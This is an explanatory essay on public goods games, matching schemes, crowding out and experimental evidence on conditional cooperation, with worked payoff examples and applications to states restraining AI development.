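# Matching Mechanisms and Conditional Cooperation in Public Goods, and What They Predict for AI Restraint Between States

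## What is a public goods problem, and what does it mean to match?

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it. Street lighting, national defence and a stable climate are the usual examples. Economists define such goods by two properties. A good is non-rival when one person's use of it leaves as much for everybody else, which is true of a piece of music but not of a bowl of rice. It is non-excludable when nobody can keep others from using it. For example, a householder who pays for a street lamp cannot stop the neighbours from walking home in its light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, Paul Samuelson set out the idea of non-rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave proposed excludability as a criterion a few years later.

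Plenty of goods have only one of the two properties. Fish stocks are open to everyone, but each fish caught leaves one fewer for the next boat. A cinema can turn people away, but an extra viewer takes nothing from the others. Which properties a good has can also change with technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, whereas digital broadcasters can now shut out people who have not paid. Most important for the arguments below, nobody can choose their own level of a public good. Once an army defends a country, every inhabitant gets the same defence, including those who wanted more or less of it. Each party's benefit depends on the total supplied, not on who supplied it.

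A free rider is a party that enjoys a public good and contributes nothing to it. The temptation to become one arises under three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* entry sets out:

- what a party gets from the good depends mainly on how much the others contribute;
- a party's own contribution is likely to cost it more than it gets back;
- its decision has little effect on how much the others contribute.

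Under these conditions, a party can reason that it will benefit anyway if the others supply the good, and that its own share won't be enough to produce the good if they don't. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and the good isn't produced. This is a free rider problem even though nobody benefits from anyone else's contribution.

Contributing can mean handing something over, such as taxes or military service, or holding back, as when a factory limits its pollution. AI restraint, meaning a state's decision to slow, cap or delay its development of advanced AI when it could do more, looks like a case of holding back. The state that slows down bears the burden, while its rivals share in the lower risk of catastrophe. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that nations may underinvest in safety for this reason. The philosopher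 Joe Carlsmith disputes the likeness in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, arguing that a state with enough to fear from catastrophe may want to hold back whenever its rival does.

### Equilibrium and efficiency

In the smallest version of the problem, two people each choose whether to contribute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, there is no station and both end at zero.

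Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, because he gains 100 instead of 25 if she pays, and breaks even instead of losing 50 if she doesn't. Not paying is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. (A choice is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better.) The same is true for Sally, so neither pays, and each misses the 25 they would have gained if both had paid. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

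The outcome in which neither pays is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium does not require anyone to have a dominant strategy, and a game can have several equilibria. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. Nash equilibria are stable outcomes, but identifying them is not enough to predict which one the friends will reach or to judge whether it is a good one.

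The efficient level of a public good is the amount that maximizes the sum of all parties' payoffs. For Bob and Sally, that is one radio station, however they divide the bill, because the station is worth a combined 200 to them and costs 150.

### The standard laboratory game

Experimenters mostly study the problem with more people and finer choices. In the usual design, which Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used and which Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, took up again, four people receive 20 tokens each. Each person decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. At the end the experimenters convert the tokens into money. A participant's payoff is

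20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A member who keeps a token gets 1 from it. If they put it in the project instead, each of the four members gets 0.4, for a total of 1.6. The 0.4 is the marginal return, the amount a contributor gets back from each unit they put into the public good. Contributing a token therefore leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off and the other three members 1.2 better off in total.

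That cost of 0.6 is the same whatever the others do, so for someone who wants only money, contributing nothing is a dominant strategy. If all four follow it, each keeps the original 20. If all four give everything, each gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. A lone free rider among three full contributors does best, earning 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 while each of the others earns 24. A person who gives everything while the rest give nothing earns 8.

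In a group of four, the dilemma exists only when the marginal return is between 0.25 and 1. Above 1, each player would gain by contributing and would have no temptation to hold back. Below 0.25, the four together would get back less than a token for each token given, so nobody would have a reason to want contributions. A return of 0.4 is within this range, nearer the lower limit.

In both studies, participants had to answer ten control questions about the payoffs before they played. This precaution matters because people who misread the rules might give tokens away by mistake, and an experimenter could take their confusion for generosity. In theory, people who understand the game and care only about money will contribute nothing, but actual participants tend to give something.

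### A two-party example

The laboratory game is linear, so the eightieth token in the project is worth as much as the first. This is unrealistic for many public goods, because the first units usually do the most good. Anderson et al. (1998) consider both linear payoffs and quadratic ones, in which each further unit adds less than the one before. With a small quadratic example involving two parties, A and B, we can work out exactly what different kinds of matching would do.

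Let G be the total that A and B contribute together. Each party's payoff is

10G − G²/2 − 6 × (own contribution).

The first two terms are the benefit, which both parties receive in full. The last term is the cost, which each party bears only for its own units. The parties are identical, know each other's payoffs, and choose once, at the same time.

A gains 10 − G from one more unit (the slope of 10G − G²/2) and gives up 6 to provide it, so it keeps adding units until G reaches 4. Its best reply is therefore to contribute 4 minus whatever B contributes, or nothing if B already contributes 4 or more. B reasons in the same way, so the equilibrium total is 4. Since the parties are identical, the natural division is 2 each, which gives each a payoff of 40 − 8 − 12 = 20.

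At that point another unit would be worth 6 each to A and B, or 12 in all, and would cost 6. Neither party supplies it, because the one that paid would get back only what it had spent. The efficient total counts both parties' benefits, so a unit is worth 2 × (10 − G), which falls to the cost of 6 when G is 7. If each party supplies 3.5 units, each receives a net benefit of 70 − 24.5 − 21 = 24.5. In general, the efficient amount is the one at which all users' marginal values add up to the marginal cost. The economist James Buchanan discusses this rule in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter on Econlib.

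| A gives | B gives | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 29 | 11 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

The fourth row shows why the efficient outcome is not stable by itself. If B gives 3.5, A does best by cutting its contribution to 0.5, which raises A's payoff from 24.5 to 29 and lowers B's from 24.5 to 11. B can foresee this, so a mere statement of good intentions from A gives B little reason to contribute 3.5.

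The last row shows that an efficient total can leave one party worse off. A total of 7 is efficient even if B supplies all of it, but B would then receive 3.5, far below the 20 it gets in the even equilibrium, and would never agree. Both parties get more than 20 only if each supplies between 2.75 and 4.25 of the 7 units. Two states could therefore agree that more of a good is worth having and still disagree about who should provide it.

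Neither party has a dominant strategy here. A should give 4 if B gives nothing, and nothing if B gives 4. The example is still a free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with policing, where a person may prefer not to pay towards a force that millions of others support, yet join a local patrol if there are no police at all.

Adding parties widens the gap between the equilibrium total and the efficient total. With ten parties like A and B, each would still stop where one more unit is worth 6 to it alone, so the equilibrium total would stay at 4. The efficient total would rise to 9.4, because all ten parties would benefit from every unit.

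### Four things called matching

The free rider problem arises partly because a party's decision has little effect on what the others contribute. Matching changes this by linking each party's contribution to the others'. David Hume described the effect of such a link in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40; quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. A thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Hume's pair needed no formal scheme because, with only two of them, each one's effort already depended on the other's. Larger groups, and pairs with less trust, have to create that link deliberately.

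People use the word "matching" for at least four arrangements with quite different consequences. To compare them, suppose that B contributes 3 units in the two-party example.

A matching rate is the amount a party promises to add for each unit another party contributes. If A announces a rate of one half and B contributes 3 units, A adds 1.5, on top of anything it gives outright. The rate works like a discount for B. A unit still costs B 6, but it now raises the total by 1.5 units, so B pays only 4 for each unit of the good. A adds half of any extra amount B contributes, however small.

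A conditional pledge is a promise to contribute that takes effect only if specific parties, or enough parties, also contribute. Suppose A pledges 3.5 units if B gives at least 3.5. If B gives only 3, the pledge lapses and A owes nothing. A's response is all or nothing, so another half unit from B would bring in the full 3.5 from A.

Under a common commitment, A and B negotiate one rule or level, often a minimum, that binds every participant in the same way. If they agree on 3.5 units each and B contributes only 3, B is in breach, and the consequences depend on the agreement's terms. Under individual commitments, each party names its own contribution, whatever the others choose.

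Copying the other side's last move requires no promise. If B gave 3 units, A gives 3 next time. Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. It makes sense only when the parties meet repeatedly, A can observe what B did, and B cares enough about later rounds for A's reply to influence what B does. The two-party example as it stands has a single round in which both parties move simultaneously, so there is no last move to copy.

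A government that says "we will if you will" could mean a conditional pledge, a commitment to a common minimum, or a habit of copying. Its rival would want to know which, because a party that merely copies can stop whenever it likes, while a pledge or a common commitment is supposed to hold once its terms are met.

A conditional cooperator is someone who contributes more when others do, or when they expect others to. Half of the participants in the 2001 experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues fit this description. Conditional cooperators match others' contributions without a matching scheme, but they lose money by doing so in the four-person game, where each token costs its giver 0.6 however much the others contribute. By contrast, a matching rate can draw contributions even from a party that cares only about its own payoff.

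## If one party contributes more on its own, do others cut back or follow?

Without a matching scheme, a party can still raise its own contribution and hope that the others follow. Standard economic theory predicts that they will tend to cut back instead, because they have less need to contribute when more of the good is already supplied. But a generous first move might also reassure the others or convince them that the good is worth contributing to. A state that slowed its AI development alone might lead its rivals to slow down too, or give them room to speed up. Experimenters have found both responses, and which prevails depends largely on the payoffs and on what each party knows.

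### Neutrality in the two-party example

In the two-party example, A and B each give 2 units in equilibrium and each receives a payoff of 20. Suppose A decides to give 3 instead, and B knows this. B's best reply is then to drop to 1, so the total stays at 4. A's payoff falls to 14 because it gives an extra unit without getting more of the good, while B's rises to 26 because it gives one unit less and gets the same amount of the good.

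Economists call it neutrality when other parties cut their contributions by as much as one party raises its own, leaving the total unchanged. Crowding out is the broader term for any case in which one party's increase causes others to contribute less, whether or not their cuts offset the whole increase.

| A gives | B's best reply | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
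| 3 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 45.5 |

A can raise the total only by giving more than 4, because B has then cut its contribution to zero. To raise the total from 4 to 5, A has to give three units more than it did in equilibrium.

Most of A's loss comes from B cutting its contribution. If B kept giving 2 when A moved to 3, A's payoff would be 19.5, almost what it was before. If B raised its contribution by just over a tenth of a unit, A would come out ahead. If B also gave 3, each would get 24, but a self-interested B will give less when A gives more.

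The one-for-one cut depends on the assumption that every unit costs 6. Suppose instead that costs rise, so that one more unit costs a party three times what it already gives. The equilibrium is still 2 each. If A now gives 3, B cuts back only to 1.75, because each further cut saves it less. B's cut offsets only a quarter of A's extra unit, and the total rises from 4 to 4.75.

### The general result and its limits

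In the best-known neutrality theorem, Warr (1983) proved that redistributing income among people who contribute to a public good doesn't change the total they contribute. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* considers any number of people who divide their incomes between private goods and gifts to a single public good. Suppose a government takes 10 from one contributor and gives it to another who is more generous. The first contributes 10 less and the second contributes 10 more, so total contributions and each person's private spending stay the same.

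The proof is short. People who contribute have already struck their preferred balance between private consumption and the public good. At given prices, the total G therefore determines how much each of them spends privately, which we can write as c₁(G), c₂(G) and so on. They give away whatever they don't spend. If the public good costs 1 per unit, then for the group as a whole

total income − G = c₁(G) + c₂(G) + … + cₙ(G).

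Only total income appears in this equation, so G can't depend on each contributor's share of it, however much their tastes differ.

The same thing happens when the government taxes contributors and spends the money on the public good. A contributor who pays 10 in tax gives 10 less voluntarily, so total funding for the good doesn't change.

Warr's result requires that everyone affected was already contributing, that nobody loses more than they were giving, and that individuals fund only one public good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalized the theorem and examined what happens when these conditions fail. Small transfers among contributors do not change the total contributed, but larger ones change who contributes and therefore the total.

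The exceptions to neutrality mostly involve people who give nothing and therefore can't cut back. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a case with three people, only one of whom contributes. If the other two each hand the contributor $1, the contributor is $2 richer and will normally spend some of it on the good. All three gain if the extra provision is worth more than $1 to each of the two who paid. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, neutrality can also fail among identical countries that take into account how their contributions affect the relative prices of private goods.

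Others may cancel only part of a unilateral increase, and Warr's theorem doesn't imply otherwise. In the tax case, the contributor loses 10 in income when the good gains 10. When A simply gives more from its own pocket, B keeps all its income and gets more of the good for free, as if it had become richer. If B would spend part of any extra wealth on the good, it cuts its contribution by less than A's increase. In the two-party example, B cuts one for one only because the amount of the good each party wants doesn't depend on its income.

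*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem in the laboratory by unexpectedly transferring income within groups. Total contributions did not change, as the theorem implies. People who lost income cut their contributions by less than the theory predicts, but people who gained it also raised theirs by less, and the two deviations offset each other.

### Warm glow

If people cared only about the total a charity receives, each tax-funded dollar would reduce private donations to it by a dollar. Field studies have found a reduction of only 5 to 28 cents. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) explained the gap by supposing that people value the act of giving as well as the good it pays for. He called the satisfaction of giving a warm glow, and people with both motives impure altruists.

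Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, write such a person's payoff as

(1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g,

where x is what the person keeps, G is the total supplied and g is the person's own gift. The weight α measures concern for the total, and β measures warm glow. When β is zero, somebody else's dollar is a perfect substitute for one's own, and crowding out by a tax is complete. When β is positive, a taxed donor who cut back by the full amount would have the same G and the same x as before but less warm glow, so the donor cuts back by less. When α is zero, the donor pays no attention to what others give.

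The formula also implies that crowding out should weaken as others give more. The first dollars towards a good make the most difference, so when little has been supplied, a donor gives mainly to raise the total. As others supply more, an extra dollar adds less benefit, and warm glow becomes a larger part of the donor's reason to give.

### Measuring crowding out

The linear laboratory game is unsuitable for measuring crowding out, because self-interested players give nothing and so have nothing to cut. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) therefore used a different payoff table. Players in groups of three had seven tokens each. In the only equilibrium everyone gave three, and the best equal outcome was for everyone to give six. In a second version all players had to give at least two tokens, which stood for a tax. The tax left the equilibrium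 total unchanged, so if crowding out were complete, players would each give two fewer tokens voluntarily.

Of the 108 students who took part, 72 played these two versions. They played 20 rounds and changed groups every four rounds. They gave an average of 2.78 tokens without the tax and 3.35 with it, including the compulsory two. The two-token tax therefore raised the average contribution by only 0.57 tokens, which means 71.5% of it was crowded out. Crowding out rose to 84% in the last round before each change of groups, when players had nothing to gain from impressing their partners.

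Part of the remaining effect may be mechanical, because taxed players could not give less than two tokens. Untaxed players gave zero or one in 16% of their decisions. Raising those contributions to two, with nothing else changed, would have increased their average by about 0.25 tokens, nearly half of the difference between the groups. But taxed players also gave four or more tokens more often, in 39% of decisions against 26%, and the minimum doesn't directly account for that. Andreoni attributed it to warm glow combined with a dislike of being exploited. A taxed player knew that both partners would give at least two tokens, which limited how much they could take advantage.

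In Bolton and Katok's *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (1998), students decided how much money to give an anonymous student who had no say, so they did not have to guess what a partner would do. In one version the donor started with $18 and the recipient with $2, and in the other they started with $15 and $5. Donors who cared only about the final division would give $3 less in the second version, or nothing if they would have given less than $3 in the first. Bolton and Katok estimated crowding out at 73.7%. The shortfall from 100% was statistically significant only when they pooled two versions of the $15 treatment, so this is fairly weak evidence for warm glow. Many donors gave exactly enough to leave both people with $10, which fully offset the $3 difference.

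These two experiments measured crowding out at a single level of outside giving. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues varied the level. They paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had burned, and the student could add to a foundation's donation of books for that child. Nobody else was giving the child books. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell from $46 to $40, as if a tax had paid for the increase, crowding out was 97%, which they could not distinguish statistically from 100%. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34 and the student's money again fell by $6, crowding out was 82%. The warm-glow formula implies a decline, though the evidence that crowding out declined here is moderate (p = 0.07).

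They also raised the foundation's gift while the student still had $40. This comparison is the closest to one party giving more of its own money. Although the students lost no income, they cut their gifts by 64 cents for each extra dollar from the foundation at the low level, and by about 42 cents at the high level.

Estimates from other laboratories range from no crowding out to complete crowding out. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005, discussed by Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues) found both extremes by changing how they described the tax. In the three experiments above, the extra contribution came from a compulsory minimum, the experimenter or a foundation, so no participant had made a voluntary sacrifice that the others might feel they should reciprocate.

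### Early concessions and later bargaining

A unilateral contribution can have another drawback if the parties are going to negotiate, because it changes what each can expect if the talks fail. Michael Hoel analysed this problem in a 1991 article on emissions, *Global environmental problems: The effects of unilateral actions taken by one country*.

Suppose A and B negotiate, agree on the efficient total of 7, and split the gain over having no agreement equally. If neither has acted beforehand, each would get its equilibrium payoff of 20 without an agreement. An agreement gives them 49 together, which is 9 more than the 40 they would get without one. Each therefore gets 24.5 and contributes 3.5 units.

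Suppose that A has irrevocably committed to giving 3 units even if the talks fail. A's fallback is then 14 and B's is 26. They still gain 9 by agreeing, but an equal split of that gain leaves A with 18.5 and B with 30.5. A gives 4.5 units and B gives 2.5 to reach these payoffs. A's commitment doesn't raise the total contribution, but it moves one unit of the burden from B to A.

The total stays at 7 in this example because a unit costs the same whoever supplies it. When costs rise with the amount supplied, dividing the work differently can also change the agreed total. Hoel showed that a country's unselfish cuts before negotiations can, but need not, leave total emissions higher than if it had acted selfishly. Without negotiations, a unilateral cut in Hoel's model does reduce total emissions, although the other country offsets some of it.

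A's bargaining position weakens because A cannot take its contribution back. If A could return to 2 units when the talks failed, its fallback would still be 20 and its position would be as strong as before.

### Does it pay to move first?

So far we have treated A's extra contribution as fixed and looked at how B responds. A party that moves first and chooses its contribution strategically has a reason to give less than it would if both moved at once. In the two-party example, the total is 4 whatever A gives between 0 and 4. A therefore does best by giving nothing and letting B supply all 4, which yields 32 for A and 8 for B.

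Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* extends this argument to two parties who value the good differently. If the one who values it least goes first, total contributions are the same as when both move at once. If the one who values it most goes first, the total may be lower, because that party can refuse to contribute and leave the other to provide the good. If the parties bid for the right to go first, the one who values the good least wins.

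*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested Varian's 1994 version of the model on 192 students at Nottingham. The students played 15 rounds in pairs, with 17 tokens each, and changed partners at random. In each pair, a "high-value" player got more from the shared account than a "low-value" player. If the other player gave nothing, a self-interested high-value player would put in 15 tokens and a self-interested low-value player would put in 6.

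| Order of moves | Total in theory | Actual total | High-value player's points in theory | Actual points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 15 | 14.3 | 1,150 | 1,289 |
| Low-value player first | 15 | 13.3 | 1,150 | 1,293 |
| High-value player first | 6 | 10.2 | 1,340 | 1,203 |

As in Varian's model, the total was lowest when the high-value player went first. The model also predicts that high-value players who go first will earn the most by giving nothing, but they earned less than high-value players in the other two orders.

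Second movers often punished a low opening contribution by giving less than was best for themselves. They did this in 49% of games when the low-value player went first, but in only 9% when the high-value player did. About two-thirds of the punishments followed an opening contribution of two tokens or fewer. Punishment became more common as the players gained experience.

Three further versions of the game are more discouraging for a party considering leading. In these versions, the low-value player got so little from the good that, in theory, the high-value player would supply 15 tokens whoever went first. When high-value players did go first, their partners mostly left the contributing to them. High-value players earned 1,164 points on average when they went first and 1,321 when they went second. Low-value players earned 1,219 points when they went first and 1,373 when they went second.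 Second movers were thus willing to punish a partner who gave too little, but did much less to reward one who had already given a lot.

This matters for unilateral action because the party most likely to go first is often the one that cares most about the good. If the others know it will supply the good anyway, they lose little by contributing less.

### Leading by example

Leadership looks more promising in the linear game, where one person contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide. Followers have no financial reason to cut back, because contributing a token costs them the same whatever the leader gives. Conditional cooperators give more after a generous start, so a leader can attract contributions without crowding out anyone who cares only about money. The experiment by Gächter and colleagues was a harder test for a leader, because the more a player's partner had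 given, the less reason the player had to give.

Werner Güth, Vittoria Levati, Matthias Sutter and Eline van der Heijden studied leaders of this kind in a 2007 article, *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. Groups in which one member went first contributed more than groups in which everyone contributed at the same time. Contributions were higher still when the leader could exclude a member. But when groups could decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one.

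A second 2007 article, *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* by Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund, finds a narrower effect of leading by example. In some pairs both players knew what a contribution would return, and in others only the leader knew. Leading raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the return, but it made no difference to total contributions when both players did.

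To see why better information makes an example persuasive, suppose that a contribution costs 1 and returns 0, 0.75 or 1.5 to each of two parties, with equal chances. A follower who knows only these odds expects a return of 0.75 and keeps its money. Now let the leader learn the true return and move first:

- If the return is 0, the leader has no reason to give.
- If it is 0.75, a leader who gives alone loses 0.25, but one whose follower copies it gets back 1.5 for an outlay of 1.
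- If it is 1.5, giving pays whatever the follower does.

The leader therefore gives in the last two cases. A follower who sees a contribution can rule out a return of 0, because a leader who knew the good was worthless would not have given. The follower now expects a return of 1.125 on average, so it gives too. When the return is 0.75, both end up 0.5 better off than if neither had given. If the follower had known that the return was 0.75, neither would have given.

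Bolton and Katok suggest a similar reason why government grants crowd out so few donations in the field. Governments can usually investigate a charity more thoroughly than private donors can, so donors may treat a large grant as evidence that the cause needs support. The grant would then attract some donations while displacing others.

The two 2007 articles differ on whether a leader's example leads others to contribute more when everyone already knows what the good is worth. Repetition may explain part of the difference. Güth and colleagues kept the same groups across rounds, so a follower had a selfish reason to encourage the leader to keep giving, whereas Potters and colleagues changed the pairs every round.

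Followers in such experiments typically give less than their leader, so the leader contributes more than an equal share. Whether the leader still gains depends on how closely they follow. In the four-person game, each token the leader gives costs it a net 0.6, and each token a follower gives returns 0.4 to the leader. If each of the three followers matches a fraction m of the leader's contribution, the leader gains 1.2m − 0.6 per token it gives, compared with a group in which nobody gives, so it breaks even when they match half.

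Suppose the leader gives all 20 tokens and each follower gives 12. The leader earns 22.4 and each follower earns 30.4. Everyone earns more than the 20 they would have had without contributions, but the leader earns the least. If one follower then gives nothing, the leader's earnings fall to 17.6, and it would have done better not to lead.

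## How many people cooperate only if others do?

In the four-person game, a leader loses money unless its followers match at least half of what it gives. Whether they will depends on how many people match others' contributions, and how closely. Watching people play the ordinary game doesn't reveal this, because a player who gives 5 tokens may give 5 whatever the others do, or may be a conditional cooperator who expects the others to give 5.

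To separate these cases, experimenters use the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they would do for each possible choice by others. Reinhard Selten proposed it in 1967, and Fischbacher and colleagues adapted it to the public goods game in their 2001 experiment.

### How the strategy method works

The participants were 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. They played the standard game once, in groups of four, in three steps:

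1. Each student decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, without knowing what the others had chosen. This was the unconditional contribution.
2. Each student filled in a table with 21 entries, one for every average (rounded to a whole token) that the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20. Each entry stated what the student would give in that case.
3. A participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, and the other three members' contributions came from their unconditional choices.

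Suppose three members chose 4, 6 and 8 tokens, and the die picks the fourth. The average is 6, so the experimenters look up the entry for 6 in the fourth member's table. If that entry is 5, the group has contributed 23 tokens. The first three members earn 25.2, 23.2 and 21.2, and the fourth earns 24.2.

Any entry could end up counting, so the students had a financial reason to take each one seriously. They also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation for generosity. A student who wanted only to make money would have entered zero all 21 times.

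Thirteen students (30%, which Fischbacher and colleagues round up to a third) gave nothing however much the others gave. Twenty-two (50%) were conditional cooperators. Six (14%) had hump-shaped tables: they roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Three fitted none of these patterns.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' average contribution exactly. Most leaned towards keeping money for themselves, and 11.9% of the entries in their tables were above the others' average. The typical pattern was therefore imperfect conditional cooperation, in which people raise their contributions when others do, but by less.

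The unconditional choices mostly agreed with the tables. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average, and free riders gave 2.0, which is odd because they had entered zero throughout their tables. They might have hoped to draw a larger contribution from the member whose table counted, but they would lose money doing this if that member matched the average exactly. Raising the average by one token takes three extra tokens, at a net cost of 1.8, and the extra token that member then contributes returns only 0.4. Some of these students must have wanted to give a little, or misjudged the payoffs.

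### Do the shares hold up elsewhere?

If half of a sample of 44 are conditional cooperators, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) therefore pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They tightened the definitions of the types, which had varied between replications, and reclassified everyone. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was still frequent, while very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did.

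Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) report in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* that the average share of conditional cooperators in that review was 62%. In their own experiment in Lausanne, they classified 76% of the 845 participants as conditional cooperators and 10% as free riders.

There is less evidence on how the shares vary between countries. In 2009, Herrmann and Thöni repeated the experiment of Fischbacher and colleagues in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types. *The determinants of trust* extended the method from students to large representative samples in six OECD countries. It measured the slope of each person's table, which shows differences between people with the same type label. A person who adds one token for every two that the others add and a person who adds one for one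 are both conditional cooperators, but a leader would much rather have the second as a follower.

### Does a person keep the same type?

Fischbacher and colleagues asked their students to fill in the table again after the experiment, without pay, and got almost identical answers. This is weak evidence of stability, since the students could have remembered their first answers. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok measured the same people's preferences repeatedly over five months for a 2012 article. The overall distribution hardly changed, but individuals' preferences were less stable.

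A harder test is whether people's types are stable across games. The comparison is often with the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other responds. Eichenseer and Moser (2023) note in *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* that this game can sort people into types with only three questions, which makes it an attractive substitute for the 21-entry table.

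However, the type a person shows in this game depends on the payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) varied the payoffs and found that most second movers changed strategy from one version to another. Conditional cooperation was more common when second movers would gain less by defecting, and when their defection would cost the first mover more.

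People with a steady concern for others would behave this way if they stopped acting on it once it cost them too much. So would people who choose partly at random, because they make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. In a second study, Baader and colleagues estimated each person's concern for others and randomness, and found that most people put positive weight on the other player's payoff. "Conditional cooperator" therefore seems to describe how a person responds to particular payoffs better than it describes a fixed trait, since the same person may match a rival's contribution when matching costs little and free ride when it costs a lot.

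### Why people match

In *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) tried to separate several reasons people might match others' contributions. Reciprocity means repaying kind intentions with kindness and unkind ones with unkindness. Inequality aversion is a willingness to pay to reduce the gap between one's own earnings and others', however the gap came about. Conformists do what others do because they take it for the norm or suspect the others know better. Confused participants may match because they misunderstand the payoffs and think matching will earn them more.

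If the other members all give the same amount, people with strong enough inequality aversion will match it exactly. Suppose the other three each give 10 tokens and the marginal return is 0.4. A participant who gives 9 ends up 1 token richer than each of them. Giving a tenth token closes the gap but costs 0.6, so the participant gives it only if being 1 ahead feels worse than losing 0.6. An eleventh would put the participant behind. If the marginal return were 0.75, the tenth token would cost only 0.25, and people with a milder dislike of inequality would match too. Matching may fall short when the others' contributions are uneven, because an average of 10 can include a member who gave nothing, and anyone who contributes earns less than that member.

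Katuščák and Miklánek gave each participant several versions of the conditional table, removing one possible motive at a time. Every group had four real people who received the payoffs.

| What sets the groupmates' contributions | What the participant responds to | Motives that could produce matching |
|---|---|---|
| Their own choices | Their average contribution | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, confusion |
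| Choices made by three people outside the group | Their average contribution | Conformity, inequality aversion, confusion |
| Random numbers | Their average contribution | Inequality aversion, confusion |
| Random numbers | The average of three unrelated random numbers | Confusion |

In the last version, the number in the table had nothing to do with anyone's contribution or earnings, yet participants still gave more when it was higher. Judging by how steeply contributions rose in each version, confusion and similar factors, such as anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence a decision), accounted for about two-thirds of the matching. Inequality aversion accounted for a quarter, conformity for a tenth and reciprocity for almost none.

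Participants who saw all the versions in one sitting may not have noticed the differences between them, so Katuščák and Miklánek gave the first and last versions to separate groups. The share due to confusion and anchoring was then 59%, or 45% among participants who showed a strong understanding of the instructions.

The small role of reciprocity is bad news for a party that hopes others will repay its generosity. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005) had earlier attributed two-thirds of matching to reciprocity and one-third to conformity, but their experiment did not isolate inequality aversion or confusion. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner (2011) separated reciprocity from inequality aversion and anchoring, and also found that reciprocity had only a small effect.

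### The case for confusion

If people match because they want to be fair or kind to their partners, they should stop when no partner can benefit. Experimenters often test this by replacing the other players with computers. Houser and Kurzban addressed the issue in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002).

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) combined this idea with the strategy method in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. Each of 72 people played in a group with three computers, which contributed at random. The experimenters told participants beforehand that they would play only with computers and that nobody else would gain from their contributions. The best choice was to give nothing, yet 36 people (50%) were conditional cooperators and only 15 (21%) were free riders, according to figures ZME Science quotes from the paper.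 The remaining 21 (29%) followed other patterns. These shares are close to those from Zurich, where the partners were human.

The same people then played with humans, and their behaviour in the two settings was correlated. Those who misunderstood how to maximize their income tended to contribute more. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that the usual control questions do not guarantee understanding, so the ten questions in the Zurich experiment are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem.

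Participants can misread the game in several ways. Some mistake it for one in which a contribution pays off only if enough others contribute, where responding to the others would make sense. Experimenters have often described contributing as "investing", which may suggest a risky venture that needs other investors. People may also infer from the table itself that their answers should vary. In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), a release from the University of Oxford, Burton-Chellew concluded more broadly that researchers should ask when and where people cooperate instead of trying to identify who does.

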